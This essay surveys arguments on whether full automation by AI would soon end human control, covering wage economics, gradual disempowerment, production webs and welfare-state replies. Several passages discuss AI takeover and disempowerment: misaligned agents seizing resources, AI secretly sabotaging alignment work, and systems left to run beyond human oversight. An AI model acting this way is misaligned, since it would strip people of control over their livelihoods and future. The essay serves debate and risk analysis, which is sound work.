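# Whether AI taking the last human job would quickly end human control

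## What the argument claims and the ideas it rests on

The short-path argument treats mass unemployment and the loss of human control as nearly the same problem, though writers on the risks of artificial intelligence usually treat them separately. It claims that once AI can do every job better and more cheaply than people, people will soon lose control of what happens. An AI able to do the last job that still needed a person would also be better than people at planning, investing, negotiating and persuading, since people do all of those for a living too. People would then earn little or nothing but still need food, land and energy that machines could use more productively. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* addresses a version of this argument to readers who hope to save themselves by buying shares in AI companies. It starts from AI that can do all mental and physical work,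 and explains how workers, then the owners of capital, and finally governments would lose their power.

The more common view treats unemployment as a near, manageable problem and extinction as a separate, remote one. Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, describes how people in casual conversation call job losses "near-term" and world-changing AI "long-term". History offers considerable support for the calm view of jobs. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett notes that two centuries of automation brought higher average wages and no lasting mass unemployment, and that most economists therefore expect automation to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. The economic historian Joel Mokyr went further on the day he won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, saying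 that his main concern about the labour market was a scarcity of workers, according to The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* (2025).

### A misunderstanding in the Senate

AI's threat to jobs and its threat to human existence came up together at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare" in the long term.

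Altman meant something else by the sentence, which opens his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). The post describes a machine that is mostly indifferent to people and wipes them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of the resources people live on. This scenario does not involve employment. Altman also complains about people who agree that such a machine would be dangerous but assume it is very far off or will never come.

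At the hearing, though, Altman answered the question about jobs. He expected AI's effect to be significant but hard to predict, and thought some jobs would disappear entirely and better ones would replace them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, doubted that the past was a guide this time, and thought AI that could replace a large fraction of human work might be fifty years away. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Given a second chance to answer, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, a viewer's post, notes that Altman did not correct the senator's interpretation.

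People mocked Blumenthal for the mistake. Two years later, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, policy researcher Jess Whittlestone wondered whether he had accidentally made a good point. She suggests that if AI replaced almost all human work, people might become so irrelevant that they had very little control over the resources they need to survive. Defenders of the short path deliberately merge the two dangers that Blumenthal had confused.

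### Tasks, jobs and full automation

Altman told the senators that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was good at "tasks, not jobs". A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to carry out, along with the work of noticing which task comes next and answering for the result. A machine that takes over some tasks in the bundle often leaves the worker more productive and still employed. (Altman's remark was about one model in 2023, and it sets no limit on what later systems can do.)

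AI could eliminate a whole occupation without ending human work. Karnofsky imagines AI that makes truck drivers unnecessary. More than three million Americans would have to find other jobs, and he expects they would. To keep them out of work permanently, AI would have to outdo them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, including care work, delicate manual work and jobs nobody has thought of yet.

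Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task, mental and physical, better or more cheaply than people. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as technology that can stand in for human workers in all labour tasks, explicitly including tasks that do not exist yet. Counting future tasks matters because displaced workers have always moved on to new ones. The last human job, correspondingly, is the last paid work for which a person is still *needed*. Long after that work is automated, customers might still prefer a human priest or nurse, and the law might still require a human judge.

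### Wages, upkeep and the labour share

Whether people could live on their work after full automation depends on what sets wages. Suppose a bakery has nine bakers, and a tenth would add $120 worth of bread a day after the cost of flour. The owner would lose money by paying the tenth baker more than that. If bakers ask for much less, owners gain by hiring more of them, and they bid against one another until pay rises to about what one more baker adds. All ten bakers end up with roughly that wage, because the owner would lose the same amount if any one of them left. Economists call the value that one more worker adds the marginal product of labour. It shrinks as more bakers share the same ovens.

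Barnett writes the same idea for a whole economy as Y = A × L^a × K^b. Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. It rises with better technology and more capital, and it falls as labour grows. In this formula, an AI that can replace a worker in every task counts as more labour.

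Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and AI workers multiply the total supply of labour by ten. If capital stays the same, output roughly quadruples and the wage falls to about 40 per cent of its old level. If capital also grows tenfold, so does output, and the wage does not change. Better technology would raise the wage in either case. But investment cannot create more land, and where a fixed stock of land is essential to production, the wage falls even when labour and capital grow in step. Barnett thinks that better technology may well outweigh this effect for many years, but that limits on land and energy will probably push wages down in the end. He puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

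"Subsistence" here means the cost of the food, land, energy and other goods that it takes to keep one person alive, and a below-subsistence wage is one that does not cover it. In an economy with only human workers, subsistence sets a floor under wages, because if wages fall below it, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. Barnett points out that machines that can replace people everywhere remove this floor. The cost of running a machine takes its place, and that cost could be far lower. A person might then have a job and still be unable to afford food, so the number of people in work is a poor guide to how people are doing.

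The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. A common rule of thumb puts it at about 60 per cent in the United States, but recent figures are lower and depend on the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that, for businesses outside farming, this percentage was 66.2 at the end of 1960 and 53.7 in early 2026. It was 53.0 per cent by the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department instead measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to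 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before modern AI, and the economist Gregory Daco holds that the recent productivity gains predate AI as well, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. About half of American income still goes to people because somebody wants their work done. These numbers therefore do not show that full automation has begun.

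### Having less power and having none

In the example with ten times the labour and ten times the capital, nobody's pay fell. But people now supplied only a tenth of the labour, so the share of total income they earned from work fell from 60 per cent to 6. If they owned little of the new capital, they would be as comfortable as before, but someone or something else would control most of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Whittlestone discusses the worry that an economy could become so geared to AI systems' activities that it stopped maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

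A fall in wages alone does not determine which of these outcomes people would face. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, stress that people also live on investments, rent and government payments. They grant that someone whose only income is a wage might starve after full automation, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or reverse what AI systems, or the institutions those systems run, do. This could happen without a machine uprising or any deaths. A population could live in luxury and still be unable to change any decision about its own future. It is also possible, at least for a time, that a few owners could keep firm control of their machines while most other people went hungry. Because "people lose power" can describe such different outcomes, it helps to specify which people and which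 power are meant.

### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of the last human job tend to mix the claims that all jobs will go quickly, that humans will lose control soon after the last job goes, and that the loss of jobs causes the loss of control. Any of these can be true without the others.

People could lose their jobs quickly without losing control. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run a company devoted to automating work, call full automation inevitable and want it as soon as possible. They picture humanity afterwards as a small elite served by trillions of digital workers. Jobs could also disappear slowly and control quickly. For example, nurses and plumbers might keep their work until 2110, and people might still lose control in 2111. The two losses could also happen together without one causing the other, if both resulted from AI that is better than people at everything,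 including politics and war.

Karnofsky suggests that AI that can do everything a successful scientist does might arrive before AI that makes less skilled workers unemployable, because research requires less dexterity and human warmth. The most dangerous systems could then appear while many people still had jobs, and the loss of the last human job would not be a turning point.

The core claim of the short-path argument is that human control would end soon after AI takes the last human job, even if automation takes a long time to reach that point. Its defenders agree less about whether job loss would cause the loss of control, and some see unemployment as one visible part of a general defeat by more capable competitors. This disagreement matters in practice because protecting jobs would protect control only if losing jobs is part of what ends it.

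### Four positions

- The loss of the last human job and the loss of human control would come close together, as the AI-risk researchers Katja Grace and Andrew Critch argue and as Borretti does.
- Wages may collapse, but people would live far better than they do now on property, investments and public payments, which is the view of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil.
- People would still have paid work, whether because new jobs keep appearing, as Altman told the Senate, or because even machines that are better at everything would be worth saving for the tasks where their lead is greatest, a reply that Barnett attributes to a number of commentators.
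- Unemployment is not what causes the danger, since an AI indifferent to people could take what they live on whether or not they had jobs, as in Altman's post of 2015, and some AI-risk researchers press this point against the talk of jobs.

The four camps disagree on different points. Those who expect paid work to continue disagree with the rest about wages. Barnett and his co-authors accept that wages may fall below upkeep, and their disagreement with the short path is about whether people without useful work could keep their resources, property rights and votes. Critics of the causal claim may be as worried as Grace and Critch, but they think the danger lies in AI systems' goals and what those systems could seize. A central question for them is therefore whether such systems would value human survival at all. People within each camp also disagree about how long the interval between the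 last job and the loss of control would be, and whether makework, meaning paid work kept up for the worker's sake, could preserve any of the influence that needed work gives people now.

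## The case that the last job and human control would go together

Supporters of the short path give different reasons for expecting it. Most of those reasons fit into one argument with six steps.

1. AI will do every economically valuable task, mental and physical, better or more cheaply than people can.
2. People will build much of this AI as agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world without waiting for instructions at every turn.
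3. The abilities that win jobs also win investments, elections, arguments and wars, so people will fall behind in all of these.
4. Keeping a person alive will then cost more than the person's work brings in.
5. Whoever controls food, land and energy will have no practical reason to spend them on people.
6. People will therefore hold power only if AI systems, or the owners of those systems, want them to.

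Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and any of them could turn out to be wrong. Step 1 is a forecast about technology, and step 2 is about what people will choose to build. Much of step 3 follows from step 1, since investing, campaigning and soldiering are also paid work. Step 4 depends on prices, and Barnett, who takes full automation seriously, doubts that step 4 will come true soon.

Step 5 is the weakest, because of the word "whoever". Suppose a hundred people own all the AI in a country of ten million, and the machines obey them. Everyone else has nothing to sell, and the hundred have no practical reason to feed them. But the hundred will still feed themselves and direct the machines, so humans remain in control even though most people have lost it. For everyone to lose control, something must also take power away from the hundred.

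Supporters of the short path fill this gap in different ways. Grace expects AI systems to have goals of their own, so the owners would lose along with everyone else. Other writers expect competition to push the owners into handing over their decisions. Critch thinks some owners would not mind being replaced.

### Losing at everything at once

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) assumes that AI will do everything better than people, that people will turn it into agents that act on their own wishes, and that those agents will not want the right things. People would then share the world with more capable agents that have different goals, and would find it harder to get resources and use them for human ends.

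People usually turn ability into influence by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace thinks that if AI shut people out of salaries alone, that would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. But she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion. Unemployment would be only the most visible part of a general loss of power, because governments measure it every month and nobody regularly measures how persuasive people are. The campaign group PauseAI likewise calls job loss the tip of an iceberg, and points to the use of AI in deciding who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail.

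But people also have power that does not come from skill. A vote counts the same however skilled the voter is, and a landlord can collect rent without any skill. Grace makes an exception for power that the strong choose to grant, which would presumably cover votes and rents, since they last only as long as someone strong enough keeps enforcing them. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend more on motives than on ability. If AI systems upheld the law because they cared about people, or because they obeyed owners who did, people could keep their votes even if they lost every contest of skill.

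Grace considers unemployment and extinction from AI the same issue in many likely cases. She compares choosing between them to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. She accepts that unemployment could arrive without extinction if AI cared about people in the right way, and that a very capable AI could exterminate people who still had jobs.

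### Institutions that serve people because they need them

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, even for AI that improves bit by bit and never plots to seize power. They made the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a conference version called *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

The first of their six claims is that economies, cultures and governments respond to what people do and mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. The second is that people keep these systems in line openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems rely on human work and thought. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep its people fairly healthy and at least somewhat willing, even if it never holds an election. The third is that both kinds of influence would weaken if the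 systems came to rely less on people, and the results could drift away from what people want.

The fourth claim is that some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, gave clickbait as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and the makers know it is poor, but makers who switch to longer educational videos lose their audience. Giving each of them a loyal AI would not change what the market rewards.

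The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of that profit on lobbying against laws that would slow the replacement and on advertising that makes it seem normal. Finally, if all these systems went wrong together, people could lose the ability to control resources or influence events and, in the extreme case, to keep themselves alive.

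Duvenaud summarizes the central idea as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He believes that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025), where they call work most people's main bargaining chip. Their term "Intelligence Curse" describes a future in which governments and companies have human-level AI and lose their incentive to invest in people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives the same worry as a reason to tax AI early, while governments still have some incentive to do so.

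The history gives this idea only partial support. Societies that badly needed labour have also kept slaves and serfs, so being needed seems to protect people's lives better than their freedom. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) similarly argues that dictators have often ignored what their people wanted but have still had to keep them alive and working, and to worry about rebellion. He agrees with nearly all of the six claims and doubts only that taxes matter much. He thinks ordinary people's influence rests on what they could do if things got bad enough, which includes refusing to work. That threat would have no force against a state that used machines for its work and fighting.

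The claims about culture are less familiar, and Duvenaud explains them using the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. Groups whose beliefs kept them from working, fighting or having children tended to lose out to other groups, and this kept most cultures compatible with human life. If machines did the work and the fighting, a culture could become hostile to people and still prosper.

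In his sceptical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson praises this point but doubts that it leads to disaster. He argues that AI might produce most films, songs and ideas, but people with money would still choose among them. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. *Memetic Capture* (2026) contains a possible answer, which is that culture shapes the tastes by which people judge culture, so a harmful shift might look to everyone like an ordinary change in what people want. This answer seems stronger for ideals than for health or money, because people may not notice that their ideals have changed, but their friends will probably notice if they stop looking after their health.

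*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, considers teams of people and AI whose work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. If such teams did better than people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while people still had the jobs, well before AI took the last one.

### Whether the owners would lose too

Davidson accepts that these pressures could take power from most people, but he argues that the owners of capital would keep theirs. After human wages disappeared, some people would still own capital, and they would receive the income that had gone to workers. Their AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more copies of them until those wages fell to the cost of running a machine, and governments could tax whatever was left.

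Davidson makes the same argument about states. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI were loyal and truthful, it would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and a group that small ought to be able to agree on how to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite loyal AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people didn't intend. He calls his post rough notes after a couple of days' reading, so the factor of ten is only an impression.

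Mowshowitz answers this kind of objection by adding a seventh claim to the six. He expects people to let more and more AI systems run without an owner's direct control, because systems that have to wait for a person are slower and make worse decisions. A company that checked every decision with its human directors would lose to one that did not. Duvenaud similarly argues that once machines perform surgery better than people, a hospital that put a human surgeon in charge would seem as irresponsible as one that let a visiting child operate. In both examples, people would be removed from control by others trying to do their jobs well, without any dislike of people.

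The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected checks and balances to last, since Chinese and American AI systems were unlikely to join forces against people. Mowshowitz replies that the scenario does not involve AI systems joining forces. He sees no reason why rivalry among machines would protect people, since rivalry among people has never protected monkeys.

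This reply answers Cowen better than it answers Davidson, who thinks that owners can hand over the work and keep the proceeds. An owner could let AI run a business without oversight and still collect the profits. Many people with pensions already expect money from companies they partly own, most of which they could not name. But pension savers can rely on courts and police staffed by people, and under full automation machines would do that work too. The owners' claims would then depend on the loyalty of those machines. Davidson would probably be right if the machines were reliably loyal, but if they were even slightly unreliable, the owners might lose their share a little at a time, with no single loss large enough to make them act.

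Duvenaud conceded to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever. He expects only that they would be very vulnerable, like a head of state who does not understand the economy he presides over. He also gives two reasons why loyal AI might not be enough. The first is that people sometimes fail to stop a disaster they see coming, as with world wars. The second is that governments might keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow citizens only restricted versions that would refuse, for example, to organise an effective protest. This would help governments overpower citizens, but it doesn't explain why the people running the governments would lose power to machines.

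After objecting to the scenario, Davidson tried to build the strongest version of it he could. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that does not seek power but does not fully serve people either. People who use it gain large advantages and pick up beliefs that excuse using it. They decide that AI deserves some resources for its own projects, or that the world in twenty years is not their concern, and they buy AI that plays down the danger. More cautious people keep their investments but become a shrinking minority.

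Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for years, because companies would have millions of AI systems work on fixing the problem, and those systems might well succeed. If they failed because they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would come from AI that seeks power, which is a more familiar worry.

People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off large political conflicts before the technology arrived. He compares this to a rumour that a bank is failing, which can ruin a sound bank if enough customers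 believe it.

Kulveit and his colleagues reply that those who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who give in. This is convincing for one company among many, or for a small country, but it would matter much less if the few countries that lead in AI agreed on limits. Jedlička shows that a forecast without any resistance is incomplete, but not that resistance would succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that heavy dependence on AI would not be enough to disempower people permanently. They would also have to lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

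### An economy with no people in it

Critch has been describing a slow route to extinction for years. In his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he gives several scenarios in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or machine causes it. In the best known, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

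For example, a mine could sell ore to a smelter, which sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. If machines run all three, this circle needs electricity and spare parts but not food. The companies are one another's customers, so the usual reassurance that companies will always need customers does not help people here. Farms, hospitals and schools serve people and are of no use to the circle. In a 2024 post, Critch calls the spread of such industries "industrial dehumanization". He expects people would die from its side effects, such as pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict.

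An early critic of the production web asked when a company whose machines did what its shareholders wanted would start acting against those shareholders. Critch answered in 2024 that some powerful people would accept the outcome. He calls it "successionism" when people expect machines to replace humanity within their lifetimes and are content with that. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy without humans, and to gain power from it until machines replace them too. Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this, because some of the people it obeyed would not care whether humanity survived.

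Critch makes the most direct attempt to explain why the owners would lose too, but his evidence is thin. He thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel comfortable with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who are not a random sample. Even if he is right about the numbers, people who strongly oppose extinction now hold most of the world's money and political power. A small minority could get its way only if abandoning human customers were so profitable that the minority outgrew everyone else, so Critch's argument depends on competition about as much as that of Kulveit and his colleagues.

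In 2024 Critch also estimated an 85 per cent chance that everyone would be dead by 2050. This was the sum of a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems in a way that led to extinction, and a 50 per cent chance that they would get through that period but gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of the first risk before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the 2040s.

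The second number, 50 per cent, is more pessimistic than it looks, because Critch counted any extinction that began with an early loss of control under the 35 per cent, even if industry caused the deaths. The other 50 points therefore come out of the remaining 65. This means he thought that even if people kept control of the first systems, they would still die out about three times in four. He based these figures on his own judgement rather than a calculation, and asked readers to help change them. He was already running a health-care business, and he explained in the same post that he chose health care as one of the industries that give an economy a reason to look after people.

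### Forecasts that assume people stay in charge

Mowshowitz objects that many forecasts about AI and jobs assume, without saying so, that people will stay alive and in charge, usually with today's governments and property rights still in place. He calls this assumption a kind of magic going on in the background.

Mowshowitz's example is a forecast by Seb Krier, a writer on AI policy, which Mowshowitz otherwise admires. Krier grants that AI might one day be so far ahead that people would only get in the way of production, but he says people would remain the beneficiaries even then. They might ask for an underwater theme park, and the machines would build it and prefer that nobody came to help. Mowshowitz asks why the machines would still be building theme parks for people. Once he grants the assumption, he agrees with much of what Krier expects for the next decade or two. He asks only that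 forecasters state the assumption.

Economists always hold some things fixed, and it is fair for a study of the minimum wage to ignore nuclear war, which the minimum wage would not cause. But the same AI that takes over the work might also take over the institutions that job forecasters hold fixed, so that assumption deserves at least a sentence in their forecasts. One respondent to a 2026 study by Imagining the Digital Future made a similar complaint about being asked how societies could become more resilient in the age of AI. He wrote that the questions "seem premised on the continued existence of humans".

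Whittlestone's argument that job losses would lead to powerlessness assumes that people fail to keep some high-level control over the AI systems in the economy, an assumption she calls debatable. An economist who expects comfort after full automation and a researcher who expects ruin may therefore agree about every wage and price, and disagree only about whether people would keep that control.

### One crushing step or many small ones

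The six steps leave open how suddenly people would lose control. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an abrupt loss. They write that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, the AI will most likely use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process. Most people might still have jobs on the day this happened. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports that Duvenaud thinks AI companies have concentrated on preventing such takeovers and neglected a quieter danger, that AI will outcompete people in every part of society. Grace considers the difference secondary. She writes that AI agents with their own agendas might win "in one crushing step" or in a trillion small and familiar ways.

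The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) compares with the work of Kulveit and his colleagues. AI systems could actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Yudkowsky and Soares describe something like an extreme form of domination. The automated companies in Critch's stories could incapacitate people without dominating them, by outbidding them for the land and energy they need to live.

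Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" only means the process is not a sudden takeover, and that all of it might still happen within a few years. Karnofsky suggests that the most dangerous systems could arrive while many people still have jobs, which would shorten the process further.

Duvenaud thinks a mixture of the two routes is most likely. For a while, people would lose touch with the institutions that govern them as machines took over much of the army and the civil service. Then somebody or something would seize power quickly, perhaps in a coup. In the past, people who wanted to stop a coup could go on strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire on them. By that stage, a strike would not stop one, and few soldiers would be human.

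## The case that people would live well without jobs

Most people could grow richer even if wages fell below the cost of staying alive, provided their other income grew enough. Barnett and colleagues expect income from investments, rent and public payments to grow enormously after full automation. A human workforce takes decades to grow, but people could add AI workers quickly, so output would multiply and the new wealth would have to go to somebody. In his earlier essay for Epoch AI, Barnett also included charity as a source of income people could live on.

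*Life after work* ends by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize, its three authors' automation company. The authors stand to gain if readers come to welcome automation, which is a good reason to check their evidence but not to dismiss it. Dario Amodei also sells AI, as head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous. He expects very fast growth but fears it could come with lasting extreme inequality.

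### Children who stopped working

In traditional farming societies, children often helped on the farm from the age of five. Then machines such as the mechanical reaper and combine harvester let people grow more food per hour, and factories made clothes and other goods cheap. Families that no longer depended on their children's earnings stopped sending them to work, and governments set up mass schooling and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think the same could happen to adults, and suggest that future laws might treat human work as superfluous or even inhumane.

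But a ten-year-old who left a cotton mill went home to parents who loved her and still earned wages. She would also be a worker again in a few years, so employers and governments had a reason to teach her to read. An adult replaced by a machine has no such support unless she owns assets or the state looks after her.

The paper's best reply is that taxpayers in rich countries already support many retired and disabled strangers whose families could not, and do so more generously as they get richer. Adults would also own some of the machines, so they could provide for themselves as parents provide for children. This reply is fair, but it relies on the welfare state and on ownership, and the history of child labour offers little evidence about either.

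### A century of social spending

The evidence about the welfare state is stronger. In developed countries, public spending on pensions, health care, disability, unemployment, housing and families rose from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. Barnett and colleagues report the same pattern in virtually every country that has grown richer, and expect AI to continue it.

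During that century, though, the people who received the money, or their relatives, were also workers, soldiers and increasingly voters. Bismarck introduced national pensions in Germany in 1889 partly to draw workers away from the socialists, who could organise strikes. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes a "thin veneer" view, close to Duvenaud's, that this bargaining power explains most of the generosity and would disappear once workers were no longer needed.

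Pensioners are the best evidence that people don't have to be useful to get a decent income from the state. They have stopped working, nobody expects them to fight, and they receive a large share of public money. Barnett and colleagues add that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could, and that campaign spending has little effect on how people vote.

But pensioners vote, and younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. The research on campaign money has a similar limit. It measures what rich people can buy in countries where their employees, police officers and soldiers are all voters. Nobody has been able to measure what owners could do if machines did those jobs. The spending trend is good evidence that people without jobs can live well in a functioning democracy, but it cannot show that the democracy would keep functioning.

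### Qatar's citizens and their workers

In Qatar, migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce, and only citizens can claim most government benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is worth more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues imagine humanity in the position of Qatar's citizens and AI in that of the migrants, with perhaps thousands of robots for each person.

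The comparison with Qatar is better than it may look, because a migrant engineer in Doha may be far more capable than the official who renews his visa, yet the official still decides whether he stays. Skill does not automatically bring power, though some defenders of the short path assume it does. But the official can decide because Qataris control the state, the courts and the army, and can send the engineer home. Under full automation, machines would also do the work of judges, soldiers and border guards, and they would have no home country to be sent back to.

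A possible reply is that Qatar already hires some judges and soldiers from abroad, and they obey. Engineers might also build machines that want to serve people, whereas Gulf employers can't give migrants that desire. If engineers could do this reliably, machines would be safer servants than people have ever been. Qatar offers no evidence on whether engineers can.

Ordinary Qataris also have little say over their government, which the emir appoints. They live comfortably without being in control, so even reproducing Qatar's system exactly would address only the fear of poverty. Governments whose money doesn't come from their people's work also do not always share it. Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of the highest average incomes in Africa for years, while most of its people stayed poor. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, shared the money widely. Since Barnett and colleagues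 limit their reassurance mostly to rich democracies, Norway would have been a better example for them than Qatar.

### A pension of $150,000 from the age of 18

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold increase in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation could do. They write that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the country could close the funding gap in the Social Security pension system, lower the retirement age to 18, and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

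They don't show their calculation, but a rough one using round numbers comes close to their figure. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost about $40 trillion a year. GDP is now a little over $30 trillion and federal revenue is about $5 trillion. If both grew tenfold, GDP would be about $300 trillion and revenue about $50 trillion. The government could then make the payments and have $10 trillion left, which is more than its budget today.

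So the calculation holds if the rest of the government stays roughly its present size. If spending on defence, health care and everything else also grew tenfold, the government would need to collect around 30 per cent of GDP instead of 17. Many European governments already collect more than that.

The assumption about tax is more doubtful. About two thirds of federal revenue now comes from payroll taxes and income tax on wages, and most of that would disappear along with the wages. To keep revenue at 17 per cent of GDP, Congress would have to raise nearly all of it from profits, rents and capital gains. The rate need not be high, since those incomes would make up almost the whole economy, but the tax could be hard to collect. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that capital moves abroad far more easily than workers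 do, and they expect tax havens and creative accounting if countries don't cooperate.

What $150,000 would buy also matters. Machine-made goods would probably be very cheap, but land and energy, which Barnett expects to become the main limits on the economy, might not be. GDP could rise tenfold mostly through more computing and gadgets, with little more housing than before.

Another difficulty is that wages could fall before the economy has grown enough to support people without jobs. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year takes about nine years to become ten times as large, and at 3 per cent it takes 78. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed this "messy middle" in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell thinks it would take bad luck for this to happen, because machines good enough to replace a large part of the workforce would very likely make output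 grow fast too. That seems right for the United States as a whole, but national growth might not help someone who has rent due this month.

### People and countries that own almost nothing

Barnett and colleagues expect even small holdings to be enough for a comfortable retirement, and note that most families own a house or a retirement account. But wealth is spread unevenly. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ordinary people therefore own least of the property that would gain most from automation. Many families' main asset is a house, which Patel thinks is a poor asset for an AI economy because a house's value comes mostly from being near other people.

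Trammell is more hopeful about small savings. At a return of 30 per cent a year, $10,000 becomes nearly $140,000 in ten years. But someone who has lost her wage may need to live on her savings in the meantime, and $10,000 might not last her six months. Small savings would help people who could afford not to spend them, and the rest would need help from the state straight away. Imas suggests a negative income tax, under which the government pays anyone whose income falls below a set floor, because it would start to work on the day it became law.

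Most people do not live in rich democracies. Many poor countries have tried to grow by selling cheap labour, as Bangladesh has with clothing. That would stop working if machines could sew shirts more cheaply near the customers, and Bangladesh cannot tax profits that a company earns and keeps in California. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may reverse development based on cheap labour and widen the gaps between countries.

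Trammell thinks poor countries should both buy shares across the whole AI economy and retrain workers, but he would put buying shares first. Patel doubts that Nigeria owns much of Anthropic or of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. Trammell replies that private firms closed to ordinary investors make up well under a fifth of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. The larger problem is that poor countries have little to invest. Investing 1 per cent of Nigeria's national income in these shares would amount to roughly $10 per person.

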